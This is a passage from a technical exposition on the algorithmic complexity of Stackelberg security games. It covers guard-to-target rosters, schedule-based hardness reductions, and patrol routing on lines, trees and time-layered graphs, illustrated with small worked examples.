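- r_i x_i + c_i (1 − x_i) ≥ u for every target i,
- x_i = Σ_j a_ji ≤ 1 for every target i,
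- Σ_i a_ji ≤ 1 for every guard j,
- a_ji ≥ 0, and a_ji = 0 if guard j cannot protect target i.

With 10 guards and 100 targets, there are at most 1,000 probabilities a_ji but trillions of allocations. For a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender solves one such program for each target, with the attacker's constraints added.

In the example above, suppose the defender loses 10, 6 or 15 if the attacker strikes target 1, 2 or 3 while it is unguarded, and loses nothing otherwise. The following table gives one optimal solution, with entries from the slides *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions for Security* by Conitzer, Korzhyk and Letchford.

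| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Guard 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Coverage x_i | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Expected loss if attacked | 3 | 3 | 3 | |

The solution is optimal because both guards are always in use and the losses are equal, so the defender can reduce the loss at one target only by increasing it at another.

To assign guards for a shift, the defender needs a joint draw that never sends two guards to the same target. If each guard instead drew a target independently from their own row of the table, both would sometimes go to target 3, and its coverage would fall below 0.8.

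The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a draw exists. By the theorem, any table of non-negative numbers in which no row or column adds up to more than 1 is a mixture of tables of zeros and ones with at most one 1 in each row and column. Each zero-one table is a roster that sends every guard to at most one target and puts at most one guard at each target.

The rosters can be found one at a time. The first puts guard 1 at target 1 and guard 2 at target 3. Both entries are 0.7, but this roster leaves target 2 open, and target 2 must be covered with probability 0.5 by the other rosters, so this one can have a probability of at most 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both entries leaves 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 in guard 1's row and 0, 0.3 and 0.2 in guard 2's row. The remaining rosters have a total probability of 0.5, so each of them must cover target 2. Continuing in this way gives four rosters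 in total.

| Probability | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Target left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | target 1 | target 3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | target 1 | target 2 | 3 |
| 0.2 | target 2 | target 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | target 3 | target 2 | 1 |

Target 1 is open with probability 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which matches its coverage of 0.7, and the other two targets also match.

The peeling can always continue until the table is empty. At any stage, call a guard or target full if its row or column sums to all the remaining probability. Any group of full guards has nonzero entries for at least as many targets as there are guards in the group, because no column can hold more probability than one full row. Philip Hall's theorem then guarantees an assignment that uses every full guard. The same argument works for full targets, and the two assignments can be merged into one that uses every full guard and every full target. Each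 round either empties an entry of the table or makes another guard or target full, so the number of rounds is polynomial. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr cite an algorithm that takes on the order of (k + n)^4.5 steps for k guards and n targets. The 2009 air marshal paper by Kiekintveld and colleagues had shown that the required mixed strategy exists, but not how to compute it in polynomial time.

The theorem holds because every corner of the region of permitted tables is a zero-one table, and every point of a polytope is a mixture of its corners. Kiekintveld and colleagues used the same idea for interchangeable guards. At a corner of the region where each x_i lies between 0 and 1 and the entries add up to k, at least n − 1 entries are 0 or 1. Since k is a whole number, the last entry is also 0 or 1, so the corner is an allocation. More generally, if every corner of a compact program's region is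 an allowed allocation, some mixed strategy achieves the coverage probabilities the program finds. Bustamante, Bucarey and colleagues (2024) build a general method on this condition in *Playing Stackelberg Security Games in Perfect Formulations*. They solve the game over coverage probabilities, then recover the mixed strategy in polynomial time by column generation.

### Guards on schedules

A schedule is a set of targets that one guard can cover together, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights. Each guard takes one schedule, and the allocation is the union of the schedules taken. The defender's best response is to choose schedules whose union has the largest total weight, counting each target once even if it is on more than one chosen schedule. This is the maximum weighted coverage problem.

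When guards follow schedules, the sets of targets they can cover need not form a matroid. Suppose a single guard can take a schedule with targets 1 and 2 or one with targets 3 and 4, and may skip targets in either. The sets {3} and {1, 2} are both allowed, but neither target 1 nor target 2 can be added to {3}. With weights (3, 3, 4, 0), the greedy method chooses target 3 first and reaches a total weight of 4, while the other schedule gives 6.

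Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr classified these games by the size of the schedules and by whether the resources are homogeneous (all can do the same things) or heterogeneous. If every schedule has at most two targets, we can draw the targets as vertices of a graph and join two by an edge if one guard can cover both. For round trips between the United States and Europe, this graph is bipartite because each pair consists of one outbound and one inbound flight.

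| Resources | One target each | Up to two targets, bipartite graph | Up to two targets, any graph | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Heterogeneous | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The polynomial results cover Stackelberg equilibria when the two sides value targets differently. The hardness results hold even for zero-sum games.

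The problem is hard only when the number of guards grows with the size of the problem. With a fixed number, the defender can try every combination of schedules in polynomial time, although this soon becomes slow. Three identical guards and 1,000 schedules give about 166 million combinations.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's Stackelberg calculation relies on the assumption that any part of a schedule is also a schedule. This assumption also matters when several agencies defend the same targets. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, Song, Ling and Fang (2023) prove that such games always have an equilibrium under this assumption but may have none without it. When the assumption holds and there are two defenders, their algorithm finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

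### Identical marshals on round trips

When the guards are identical and the pairs of targets form a bipartite graph, a compact program still works. It has one variable for each schedule, which gives the probability that some guard takes that schedule. These probabilities add up to at most the number of guards, and the total coverage of each target is at most 1. The limit on coverage does not hurt the defender, because if two guards would cover the same target, one of them can skip it.

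In the dissertation *Security Games*, Korzhyk (2013) converts the solution into rosters by arranging it as a table to which the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem applies. Each outbound flight has a row, each inbound flight has a column, and each entry is the probability that a marshal takes that round trip. Because a marshal may also cover a single flight, each outbound flight gets its own extra column and each inbound flight its own extra row. The original row or column for each flight then adds up to that flight's coverage, which is at most 1.

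In the earlier table each guard had a row, so no roster could use too many guards. Here the rows are flights, so a roster might need more marshals than there are. Korzhyk therefore uses a stronger version of the theorem. It guarantees that if the entries of the table add up to at most a whole number p, the rosters can be chosen so that each contains at most p ones. Setting p to the number of marshals makes every roster feasible.

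### Two triangles and three guards

The compact program can fail if the graph of pairs is not bipartite. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give an example with three identical guards and six targets in two groups of three. Each guard can cover any two targets from the same group, so the graph consists of two triangles. The defender gets 1 if a guard covers the attacked target and 0 otherwise.

The compact program gives each of the six edges a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 3, the number of guards. Each target lies on two edges, so its coverage is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. In the program's solution, the defender therefore always stops the attack.

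No roster achieves this. Three guards can cover all six targets only if their pairs do not overlap, but at least two of the guards must be in the same triangle, where any two pairs share a target. The best rosters put two guards in one triangle, where they cover all three targets, and one guard in the other, where one target stays open, so they cover five of the six targets.

If the attacker picks a target at random, no roster succeeds with probability above 5/6. The defender can guarantee 5/6 by choosing the open target at random, so the value of the game is 5/6 and the program's answer of 1 is too high.

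The feasible region of the compact program has a corner that is not a roster, the point with 1/2 on every edge. A roster whose pairs never overlap can include at most one pair from a triangle, so the probabilities of the three pairs should sum to at most 1. Here they sum to 3/2, so adding this inequality would exclude the point. Every odd group of targets gives a similar inequality. Jack Edmonds proved in 1965 that adding all of these inequalities removes every corner that is not a roster, but a large graph has exponentially many odd groups, so the resulting program is no longer compact.

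Kiekintveld and colleagues had already warned that odd cycles in the schedules require extra constraints, and their air marshal program assumes there are no odd cycles. Round trips avoid this problem because they form a bipartite graph, which never has odd cycles. In *Solving Security Games on Graphs via Marginal Probabilities*, Letchford and Conitzer (2013) found similar failures when the schedules are routes on a graph.

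### Solving the problem with a matching algorithm

When the guards are identical and each schedule covers a pair of targets, the game can still be solved in polynomial time even though the compact program fails, because there is a polynomial-time algorithm for the defender's best response. The algorithm turns the coverage problem into a matching problem, in which overlaps cannot occur.

1. Remove overlaps. If two guards' pairs share a target, let one of the guards skip it. The allocation covers the same targets, so some best response consists only of pairs and single targets that do not overlap.
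2. Build a graph with a vertex for each target and an edge for each pair that a guard can cover. Give the edge between targets i and j the weight w_i + w_j.
3. Give each target i a dummy partner, a new vertex joined only to i by an edge of weight w_i. Choosing this edge means that a guard covers target i alone.
4. Find the heaviest matching with at most k edges, where k is the number of guards. No two of its edges share a target, so its weight is exactly the weight that the guards cover.

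If guards may not skip stops, a guard who covers a single target can instead take any pair that contains it. The allocation is no worse because the extra target has a non-negative weight.

Standard matching algorithms don't limit the number of edges, but adding vertices to the graph can impose a limit of k. The graph starts with n targets and their n dummies. The algorithm adds 2n − 2k extra vertices, joins each of them to every target and dummy by an edge of weight 0, and finds the heaviest perfect matching, one that uses every vertex. The extra vertices are not joined to each other, so they match with 2n − 2k of the targets and dummies. The remaining 2k must pair up among themselves, which gives exactly k edges. Using all k edges is never a disadvantage, because a matching with fewer can gain a dummy edge at an open target or, if no target is open, have a pair replaced with two dummy edges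 of the same total weight.

For example, if four targets in a row have weights 3, 4, 4 and 3 and a guard can cover any two neighbours, a greedy choice of schedules sends the first guard to the two middle targets, for a weight of 8. The second guard can then add only 3, for a total of 11. The best matching pairs the first target with the second and the third with the fourth, for a total of 14. In a triangle with weights 5, 4 and 3 and two guards, the best matching consists of the edge joining the targets of weights 5 and 4 and the dummy edge of the third target, for a total of 12.

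With this algorithm as the oracle, the ellipsoid method finds an optimal strategy in polynomial time. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr call this solution less appealing than those based on the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

### Three targets per schedule

Matching algorithms improve a set of pairs by switching along a chain. Drawing two sets of non-overlapping pairs on top of each other forms separate chains and rings, as it did with guards and targets, so an algorithm can look for an improvement by searching for one suitable chain. With triples, the drawing can branch, because a triple can overlap with three triples of the other set, and each of those can overlap with two more.

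Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr prove that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, which is NP-complete. An instance of exact cover by 3-sets consists of a set U with 3m elements and a list of triples of elements of U. The question is whether some m triples from the list cover all of U. Such triples cannot overlap, since m triples have only 3m places.

The reduction builds a zero-sum security game with

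- one target for each element of U,
- one schedule for each triple on the list,
- m identical guards, each of whom can take any schedule,
- a payoff for the defender of 1 if a guard covers the attacked target and 0 otherwise.

The value of this game is 1 exactly when U has an exact cover.

If m triples cover U, the defender sends one guard on each of the corresponding schedules every day. This covers every target, so the defender always gets 1.

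Conversely, suppose the defender has a mixed strategy that guarantees 1. Then every target is covered with probability 1, so every allocation in the mixture covers all 3m targets. Each allocation consists of at most m schedules, so the corresponding triples form an exact cover.

If U has no exact cover, every allocation misses at least one target, so an attacker who chooses a target uniformly at random can keep the value at or below 1 − 1/(3m). A polynomial-time algorithm for solving these games would therefore decide whether U has an exact cover, so solving them is NP-hard.

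Suppose there are six targets and two guards, each covering one triple of targets. If the triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and last cover every target, so the value is 1. If the last triple is {5, 6, 1} instead, any two triples overlap and leave out target 2, 4 or 6. The defender's best strategy is to choose among the three pairs of triples at random, which covers each of these targets with probability 2/3. The value is 2/3 because an attacker who chooses one of the same three targets at random limits the defender to that probability.

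The same construction shows that the DBR is NP-hard. If every target has weight 1, the best response has weight 3m exactly when U has an exact cover. Xu combines this result with the equivalence theorem to show that the game is hard to solve. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr proved hardness six years before the theorem appeared. They did not need it because a value of 1 is possible only if every allocation used covers all the targets.

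### Marshals who can fly different round trips

If guards differ in which pairs they can cover, a compact program can give coverage that the guards cannot achieve, even on a bipartite graph. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give an example with two outbound flights, A and B, and two inbound flights, C and D. One marshal can take the round trip A–C or B–D, and the other can take A–D or B–C. The compact program gives each round trip a probability of 1/2, so every flight has coverage 1. But whichever round trips the marshals take, they share exactly one flight, so together they cover only three of the four. If each marshal chooses at random, every flight has coverage 3/4, and no strategy guarantees more for every flight.

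The problem is NP-hard, so a better program would not solve it in general. Korzhyk gives the full proof, a reduction from satisfiability, in the dissertation. An instance of satisfiability has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x_1 or not x_2 or x_3", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. With p variables and q clauses, the reduction builds the following game.

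- Each variable has a ring of 2q targets, in which each target forms a pair with each of its two neighbours. The 2q pairs around the ring are alternately red and blue.
- Each clause has two targets of its own, which form one pair.
- There are q(p − 1) spare pairs, each with two targets of its own.
- Each variable has q positive guards and q negative guards.

A positive guard of the variable x can take any red pair on the ring of x and the pair of any clause that contains "x". A negative guard can take any blue pair on the ring and the pair of any clause that contains "not x". Both kinds of guard can also take any spare pair. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 otherwise.

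There are 2pq guards and 4pq targets, so the guards can cover every target only if each covers a full pair and no pairs overlap. With three variables and three clauses, for example, there are 18 guards and 36 targets. The rings contain 18 of the targets, the clauses 6 and the spare pairs 12.

The only ways to cover a ring completely with non-overlapping pairs are to use all the red pairs or all the blue ones. Either all the variable's positive guards or all its negative guards must therefore be on the ring. Guards on the ring cannot cover clauses, so this choice represents the variable's value. If x is true, the negative guards stay on the ring and the positive guards are free to cover clauses that contain "x". If x is false, the positive guards stay on the ring and the negative guards are free to cover clauses that contain "not x".

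Suppose some choice of values makes every clause true. The defender puts the corresponding guards on the rings. Each clause contains a true "x" or "not x", and a free guard of that type covers the clause's pair. There are enough free guards because each type has q of them and there are only q clauses. The remaining q(p − 1) guards cover the spare pairs, so every target is covered and the value is 1.

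Now suppose the value is 1. As in the previous proof, the defender must have a single allocation that covers everything. Set x to true if its negative guards are on its ring and to false if its positive guards are. Every clause's pair has a guard, who is not on a ring, so the "x" or "not x" that lets the guard cover that pair is true. All the clauses are therefore true. (At this step the dissertation sets the variables the other way round, which is a slip, since the sentences that follow it use the values given here.)

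For example, the clauses "x_1 or not x_2 or x_3", "not x_1 or x_2 or x_3" and "not x_1 or not x_2 or not x_3" are all true if all three variables are false. The nine positive guards then cover the three rings. A negative guard of x_2 covers the first clause, two negative guards of x_1 cover the other two, and the remaining six negative guards cover the six spare pairs.

A ring with an even number of targets is bipartite, as is a set of separate pairs, so the result applies to marshals on round trips. Kiekintveld and colleagues suggest using different types of marshal to represent different starting locations. If the number of types can grow, as it does in this reduction, solving the game is NP-hard even though every marshal makes only one round trip.

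Graph theorists have studied a closely related problem called rainbow matching. Each edge of a graph has a colour, and the task is to find as many edges as possible that share neither a vertex nor a colour. If each colour stands for a guard, and the edges of that colour are the pairs of targets the guard can cover, a rainbow matching assigns guards to pairs that do not overlap. *Complexity Results for Rainbow Matchings* (2013) proves that the problem is NP-hard even on a path whose neighbouring edges have different colours. A rainbow matching of s edges among q colours exists exactly when the q guards can cover 2q targets after we add q − s spare pairs that every guard can take. The DBR can therefore be NP-hard when guards have different pairs, even if all the pairs except the spare ones form a single path.

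*A Complexity Dichotomy for Generalized Rainbow Matchings Based on Color Classes* (2026) shows that the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm if almost every colour class is a complete multipartite graph, and is NP-hard otherwise. For guards, a complete multipartite class means that a guard's targets fall into groups and the guard can combine any two targets from different groups. A marshal who could combine any outbound flight with any inbound flight would satisfy this condition, but one who has to return from the city where the outbound flight landed generally would not. The algorithm maximises the number of edges, so it does not directly solve a DBR in which the targets have different weights.

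### Protected surroundings and limited budgets

In other games, a guard protects everything near a chosen position. In the earlier game on the complete graph, for example, a guard on a vertex covers all the edges that meet there. Each target can be protected from only two positions, but a guard may cover many targets, and the DBR is NP-hard. Xu also mentions the reverse arrangement, in which the targets are vertices and a guard on an edge covers the two vertices at its ends. This is the case of identical guards with pairs, which the matching algorithm can solve because each guard covers only two targets.

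Gan, An and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Security Games with Protection Externalities*, study guards who protect a target and all its neighbours, such as cameras that see several rooms or police units that can reach nearby sites. With equal weights, the DBR includes the dominating set problem, which asks whether k vertices can be chosen so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. Their hardness proof starts from the set cover problem, which is like exact cover except that the sets can have any size and can overlap. Each element and each set gets a target, and a set's target is a neighbour of its elements' targets and of all the other sets' targets. For the elements 1 to 4 and the sets {1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, this gives seven targets, and two guards protect them all from the targets of {1} and {2, 3, 4}. A guard at an element's target can always move to the target of a set that contains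 the element without leaving anything unprotected, so k guards can protect everything exactly when k sets cover all the elements. Gan and colleagues state the result for Stackelberg equilibria, and Xu extends it to minimax equilibria through the equivalence theorem. The original reduction already covers both, because the two sides' payoffs add up to 1, which makes the game zero-sum apart from a constant. In *Defending with Shared Resources on a Network* (2019), several resources can also strengthen the same target, and a successful attack can damage its neighbours.

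Budgets make the DBR hard even if each resource protects a single target. Suppose protecting target i costs b_i and the defender can spend at most B. The DBR is then the knapsack problem of choosing items with the largest total value within a weight limit, which is NP-hard. With costs of 6, 5 and 5, a budget of 10 and weights of 7, 5 and 5, the greedy method takes the first target and cannot afford another, while the other two together have weight 10. The allowed sets are subset-closed but do not form a matroid, since the two cheaper targets can be protected together but neither can be added to the first. If the costs are small whole numbers, the problem is still easy in practice, because an algorithm can go through the targets one by one and record the largest weight it can protect for each possible amount of spending. This takes about n × B steps, which is not polynomial in the length of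 the input because B can be exponentially large in its number of digits. Airport passenger screening has several limits of this kind, since each passenger needs a team of tools, such as an X-ray machine and a metal detector, and each tool can check only so many people. Xu points out that this problem includes the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them. If each tool can check only one passenger, two teams that share a tool cannot both work, so the defender has to find the largest collection of teams with no tools in common.

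## Patrols on graphs and moving patrols in space and time

The best-response problem is NP-hard when any three targets can form a schedule, but guards who have to travel can cover fewer combinations of targets. A ticket inspector on a train covers consecutive stations, and a patrol boat covers places within reach of one another. Such restrictions can make the problem solvable in polynomial time, depending on the shape of the network and on whether the guards are alike. If the targets also move, as ferries do, the defender has to choose a place for each patrol at each moment. When patrols move along a line with limited speed, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time, but it becomes NP-hard if their acceleration is also limited.

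### Routes on a fixed graph

Letchford and Conitzer studied games in which the targets are the vertices of a graph and each schedule is a route through it. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) gives a fuller account, with two examples from railways. A subway whose lines branch out from a central station is a tree rooted at that station, and an inspector who rides out and back covers a route that starts at the root. A high-speed railway such as the Japanese Shinkansen is a line, and an inspector can board at any station and get off at any other.

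The rules list the routes each guard can take, and guards may skip stops. The table gives the complexity of finding the best commitment.

| Graph | Guards | Single edges | Routes from the root | Routes through the root | Any routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | identical | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Line | different | NP-hard | polynomial | left open | NP-hard |
| Tree | identical | polynomial | polynomial | left open | NP-hard |
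| Tree | different | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General | identical | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| General | different | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Identical guards on a line

For identical guards on a line, a short recursion solves the DBR. Let f(i, k) be the most weight that k guards can protect among targets i to n. If no guard covers target i, the protected weight is f(i + 1, k). If a guard covers it, the best choice is the permitted route through i that reaches furthest to the right, say to target s, which gives w_i + ... + w_s + f(s + 1, k − 1). Then f(i, k) is the larger of these two values. For the earlier example of four targets in a row with weights 3, 4, 4 and 3, this gives 14 for two guards, the same as the matching algorithm.

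Letchford finds the equilibrium without a best-response oracle. A compact linear program first determines how low the defender can push the attacker's payoff, and a sweep from left to right then builds the patrols. Suppose a railway has five stations, and the defender loses 4, 2, 4, 2 or 2 if the attacker strikes station 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 while it is unguarded. Each of two inspectors rides from one station to the next and covers both. To keep the expected loss from any attack to at most 1, the defender must guard the stations with probabilities of at least 3/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2.

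At each station without enough coverage, the sweep adds probability to the ride that includes the station and reaches furthest to the right. Station 1 needs the ride 1–2 with probability 3/4, which is also enough for station 2. Station 3 needs the ride 3–4 with probability 3/4, which is also enough for station 4. Station 5 needs the ride 4–5 with probability 1/2. The probabilities add up to 2, so two inspectors are enough. They cannot achieve a loss v below 1, because stations 1, 3 and 5 need total coverage 3 − v and no ride includes two of them.

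The defender can turn the probabilities into rosters by laying the rides end to end on a strip of length 2 and cutting the strip in half, with one half for each inspector. A single random number p between 0 and 1 then assigns both inspectors.

| p | Inspector 1 | Inspector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 3–4 | 4–5 |

In the last row both inspectors visit station 4, but the defender loses nothing by this. The rides that include a given station form one unbroken stretch of the strip. If the stretch is shorter than 1, it cannot overlap itself when the two halves lie side by side. If it is at least 1 long, as it is for station 4, the station has an inspector for every value of p.

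### Different guards on a tree

If the guards differ but every route starts at the root of a tree, a compact linear program still works. Its solution is a table with a row for each guard and a column for each route. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem does not apply directly because a station's coverage comes from every route that reaches it, and so from several columns.

Letchford uses a generalisation by Eric Budish and colleagues, which applies to tables where the totals of certain groups of entries have limits. If the groups split into two families, and any two groups in the same family are either nested or disjoint, then the table is a mixture of rosters in which each group's total is rounded up or down to a whole number. Here the rows form one family and the stations form the other. Any route that reaches an outer station passes every station between it and the root, so the groups for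 two stations are nested if the stations are on the same branch and disjoint if they are on different branches. A station with a total of 0.7 therefore always has at most one inspector, and a station with a total of 1.3 always has at least one.

On a general graph, different routes from the root can reach the same station, so the groups can overlap without being nested. The problem is then NP-hard even for identical guards, by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. The reduction can use a complete graph on the root and the elements, with each triple {a, b, c} as the route from the root through a, b and c.

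If routes may pass through the root and continue down another branch, the problem is hard for different guards on the simplest kind of tree, a star, whose centre is joined to every other vertex. The reduction starts from tripartite matching. An instance has three sets X, Y and Z of m elements each and a list of triples with one element from each set. The question is whether some m of the triples use every element exactly once. The game has

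- a central target r, joined to one target for each element of X and each element of Y,
- a guard for each element of Z,
- for each listed triple (x, y, z), permission for guard z to take the route from x through r to y.

Each of the m guards can cover at most two of the 2m outer targets. The guards can therefore cover every target only if no two routes share an outer target, and the triples for these routes then form the required matching. As in the earlier reductions, the defender can guarantee that a guard covers the attacked target only if a single allocation covers every target.

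The earlier example of two marshals flying round trips fits this pattern. Whichever trips they chose, they covered only three of the four flights. If the second marshal could also fly B–D, the first could take A–C and together they would cover all four.

Xu's equivalence theorem, proved three years later, gives a way to settle the two cases Letchford left open. Letchford does not give the arguments below, which need only a fast DBR algorithm. When different guards patrol a single line, every route includes the root, so the routes together cover one unbroken stretch. At most two guards determine its ends, and an algorithm can try every pair of routes.

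When identical guards patrol a tree, each chosen route can be treated as sending one unit from each of its two ends up the tree to the root. The first unit to pass a target collects that target's weight, and later units collect nothing. With k guards, 2k units arrive at the root. Finding the best routes can then be written as an integer program in which each variable appears in at most two equations, with coefficients of 1 or −1. Edmonds and Ellis Johnson showed in 1970 that a generalised matching algorithm solves such programs in polynomial time. Both cases can therefore be solved in polynomial time, since guards may skip stops and the allocations are subset-closed.

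### Adding a layer for each moment

Xu and colleagues model patrol boats that protect ships moving along a line, such as a ferry route, on fixed timetables. The attacker chooses a ship and a time to strike, so each ship at each time point is a separate target, and its weight can change as passengers board and leave. The defender chooses routes for k identical patrols.

A time-layered graph represents the possible routes. It has a node for each place at each time point, and an arc from each node to every node that a patrol can reach by the next time point, including the one for the same place. A route is a path from a node at the first time point to a node at the last. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of time points, but the size of the graph grows only linearly.

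If each patrol protects only the node it occupies, finding the defender's best response (DBR) is a minimum-cost flow problem. The goal is to send units through a network at the lowest total cost, with as many units leaving each intermediate node as entering it.

1. Give each node a weight equal to the total weight of the ships there at that time.
2. Split the node into an entrance and an exit, joined by two parallel arcs. The first arc carries at most one unit and has a cost of minus the node's weight. The second carries any number of units at no cost.
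3. Add a source that leads to every node in the first layer and a sink that every node in the last layer leads to.
4. Send k units from the source to the sink at the lowest cost.

The two parallel arcs ensure a second patrol at the same node earns nothing. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, some optimal flow is a whole number on every arc and splits into k routes. Xu and colleagues use only the first arc, since patrols on a line never need to share a place. With both arcs, the construction works on any graph, including a map of streets or a harbour.

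The following example has three places in a row and three time points. Between time points, a patrol can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place.

| Place | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 5 |

There are 17 routes. The best one for a single patrol is A–B–C, with a weight of 15. If the first patrol keeps this route, a second patrol can add at most 8, for example by staying at C until time 2, for a total of 23.

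A flow algorithm can reroute the first patrol when it adds the second. The new patrol starts at C, moves to B at time 2 and takes over the rest of the old route, while the first patrol stays at A throughout. The routes C–B–C and A–A–A have weights of 14 and 13, for a total of 27. No pair of routes can do better, because two patrols can visit at most six nodes and the table has seven positive weights, the smallest of which is 4.

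The same flow constraints also give a compact linear program for the equilibrium. The defender sends k units of flow, which may now split into fractions, and each node's coverage is the amount of flow on its first arc. Every corner of the region of feasible flows is a set of k routes, so the defender can implement any coverage the program finds by randomizing over such sets.

### Overlapping protection ranges

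A boat usually protects everything within some radius, and the flow method remains exact if the radius is less than half the distance between neighbouring nodes. If the ranges touch or overlap, two patrols can protect the same ship from different nodes, and the method then counts the ship's weight twice.

In a simple example with a single moment, two patrols can each be at place 0, 1 or 2 and protect ships within half a unit. A ship of weight 5 is halfway between places 0 and 1, and another of weight 4 is at place 2. The flow method counts the first ship at both places 0 and 1, so it sends the patrols there for an apparent total of 10, but they protect only that ship, for a real total of 5. The best response protects both ships, for a total of 9.

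On a line, placing patrols from lowest to highest helps the algorithm avoid double counting. If a new patrol protects a ship that any earlier patrol also protects, the patrol placed just before the new one must protect it too, because all ranges have the same width. The algorithm therefore only needs to keep track of the last patrol it placed.

This works over time only if the patrols keep the same order throughout, and Xu and colleagues proved that some best response keeps them in order. If two identical patrols cross between one time point and the next, they can exchange destinations. Each then travels no further than the longer of the two original moves, so neither breaks the speed limit, and together they visit the same places. The algorithm can therefore add whole routes from the lowest to the highest, storing only the last one added. This takes polynomial time if the number of time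 points is fixed, but the number of possible routes grows exponentially with that number.

| Variant on a line | Result in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of patrols | polynomial |
| Fixed number of time points | polynomial |
| Ranges that do not overlap | polynomial |
| Equal weights for all ships and times | polynomial |
| Speed limit only, with none of these restrictions | approximate best response |
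| Speed limit and acceleration limit | NP-hard best response |

The first result comes from an earlier linear program by Fei Fang and colleagues. The program's size is proportional to N × M^(2K) for N time points, M places and K patrols. In experiments with 13 time points, it ran out of memory at four patrols. The flow method was still close to optimal when the ranges overlapped only slightly. But the complexity of the case in the fifth row, which describes ordinary patrol boats, remained open.

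### An exact algorithm for patrols on a line

*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2017) solved this case. Its algorithm finds the defender's minimax strategy for any number of identical patrols with a speed limit, and it allows any weights and overlapping ranges. It runs in time polynomial in the number of time points T, the number of ships A and the number of digits in M, the number of places. M grows exponentially with its number of digits (a million has only seven), so the algorithm cannot list every place.

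It therefore groups places into intervals that are equivalent for the defender, working backwards from the last time point. Suppose the places are numbered 0 to 20, a ship stays at place 10 for two time points, and each patrol protects ships within distance 1 and moves at most 3 places at a time. At time 2, it only matters whether a patrol is within range of the ship, so the intervals are 0–8, 9–11 and 12–20. At time 1, it also matters which of these intervals a patrol can reach next. Shifting the boundaries by 3 in each direction gives the intervals 0–5, 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 and 15–20. For example, a patrol anywhere in 6–8 can reach 0–8 or 9–11 at time 2, but not 12–20.

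Each ship creates two boundaries at each time point, and each earlier time point adds shifted copies of them. A boundary moved back s steps can be at only 2s + 1 positions, so each boundary has at most about T² copies over all earlier time points. There are T × A pairs of a ship and a time point, so the total number of intervals is O(T³A).

The second part of the algorithm describes the patrols at a single time point. It numbers them from lowest to highest and builds a "day graph" with a column for each patrol and a row for each interval. A path through the columns places every patrol in an interval, and a flow of one unit, split among many paths, represents a random placement. An arc between neighbouring patrols has a cost for a ship if the ship lies in the gap between them and neither protects it. Every unprotected ship lies in exactly one gap, so the flow counts it once, however many ranges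 overlap elsewhere.

The third part links the day graphs. For each patrol and each set of consecutive intervals, the probability that the patrol is in those intervals cannot exceed the probability that, at the next time point, it is somewhere reachable from them. A patrol that is equally likely to be at place 1 or place 5 can be certain to reach place 3 by the next time point if its speed limit is 2, but not if it is 1. The flow constraints, the costs and these links form one linear program, which minimises the largest expected loss over all ships and times. The number of patrols K need not exceed T × A, because a stationary patrol for each ship at each time would protect everything. The program therefore has polynomial size.

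To turn the solution into routes, the algorithm first removes crossings in each day graph, which never increases the expected loss. It then takes the topmost path in every day graph, joins these paths into routes, subtracts as much probability as they can all carry, and repeats. The links ensure that each patrol can travel from its place on one topmost path to its place on the next. As on the railway line, a single random number then determines where every patrol is at every time.

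Patrols may also stop anywhere on the line, provided the numbers in the input are fractions. Multiplying all the distances by a common denominator turns them into whole numbers, and rounding each patrol's position down then leaves it protecting the same ships. The multiplication can make M exponentially large, but the running time depends on M only through its number of digits.

### From the line game back to best responses

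By the equivalence theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm for these games should also give a polynomial-time algorithm for the DBR on the line. However, Xu's reduction uses games in which the defender gets 1/x_i or 2 for a covered target, whereas in the line game the defender gets 0 if a patrol protects the attacked ship and −w if not.

The reduction still works with a different choice of weights. To test whether the defender can cover every target i with probability at least x_i, set w_i = 1/(1 − x_i). If the defender covers target i with probability z_i, the expected loss there is (1 − z_i)/(1 − x_i), which is at most 1 exactly when z_i ≥ x_i. The vector x therefore passes exactly when the defender can keep the expected loss at every target to at most 1. For one guard and three targets, the vector (2/3, 1/3, 0) gives weights (3, 3/2, 1) and a loss of 1, so it passes. The vector (2/3, 2/3,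 0) gives weights (3, 3, 1) and a loss of 3/2, so it fails, as it did in the original test.

If x_i = 1, the formula would require an infinite weight, but a very large one is enough. A vector outside P⁺ violates one of the region's inequalities by at least a minimum amount that has polynomially many digits, so lowering an entry from 1 to a number close enough to 1 cannot bring the vector inside. The tests change only the weights, not the timetables, ranges or speed limit, and the 2017 algorithm accepts any weights, so the DBR on the line can also be computed in polynomial time.

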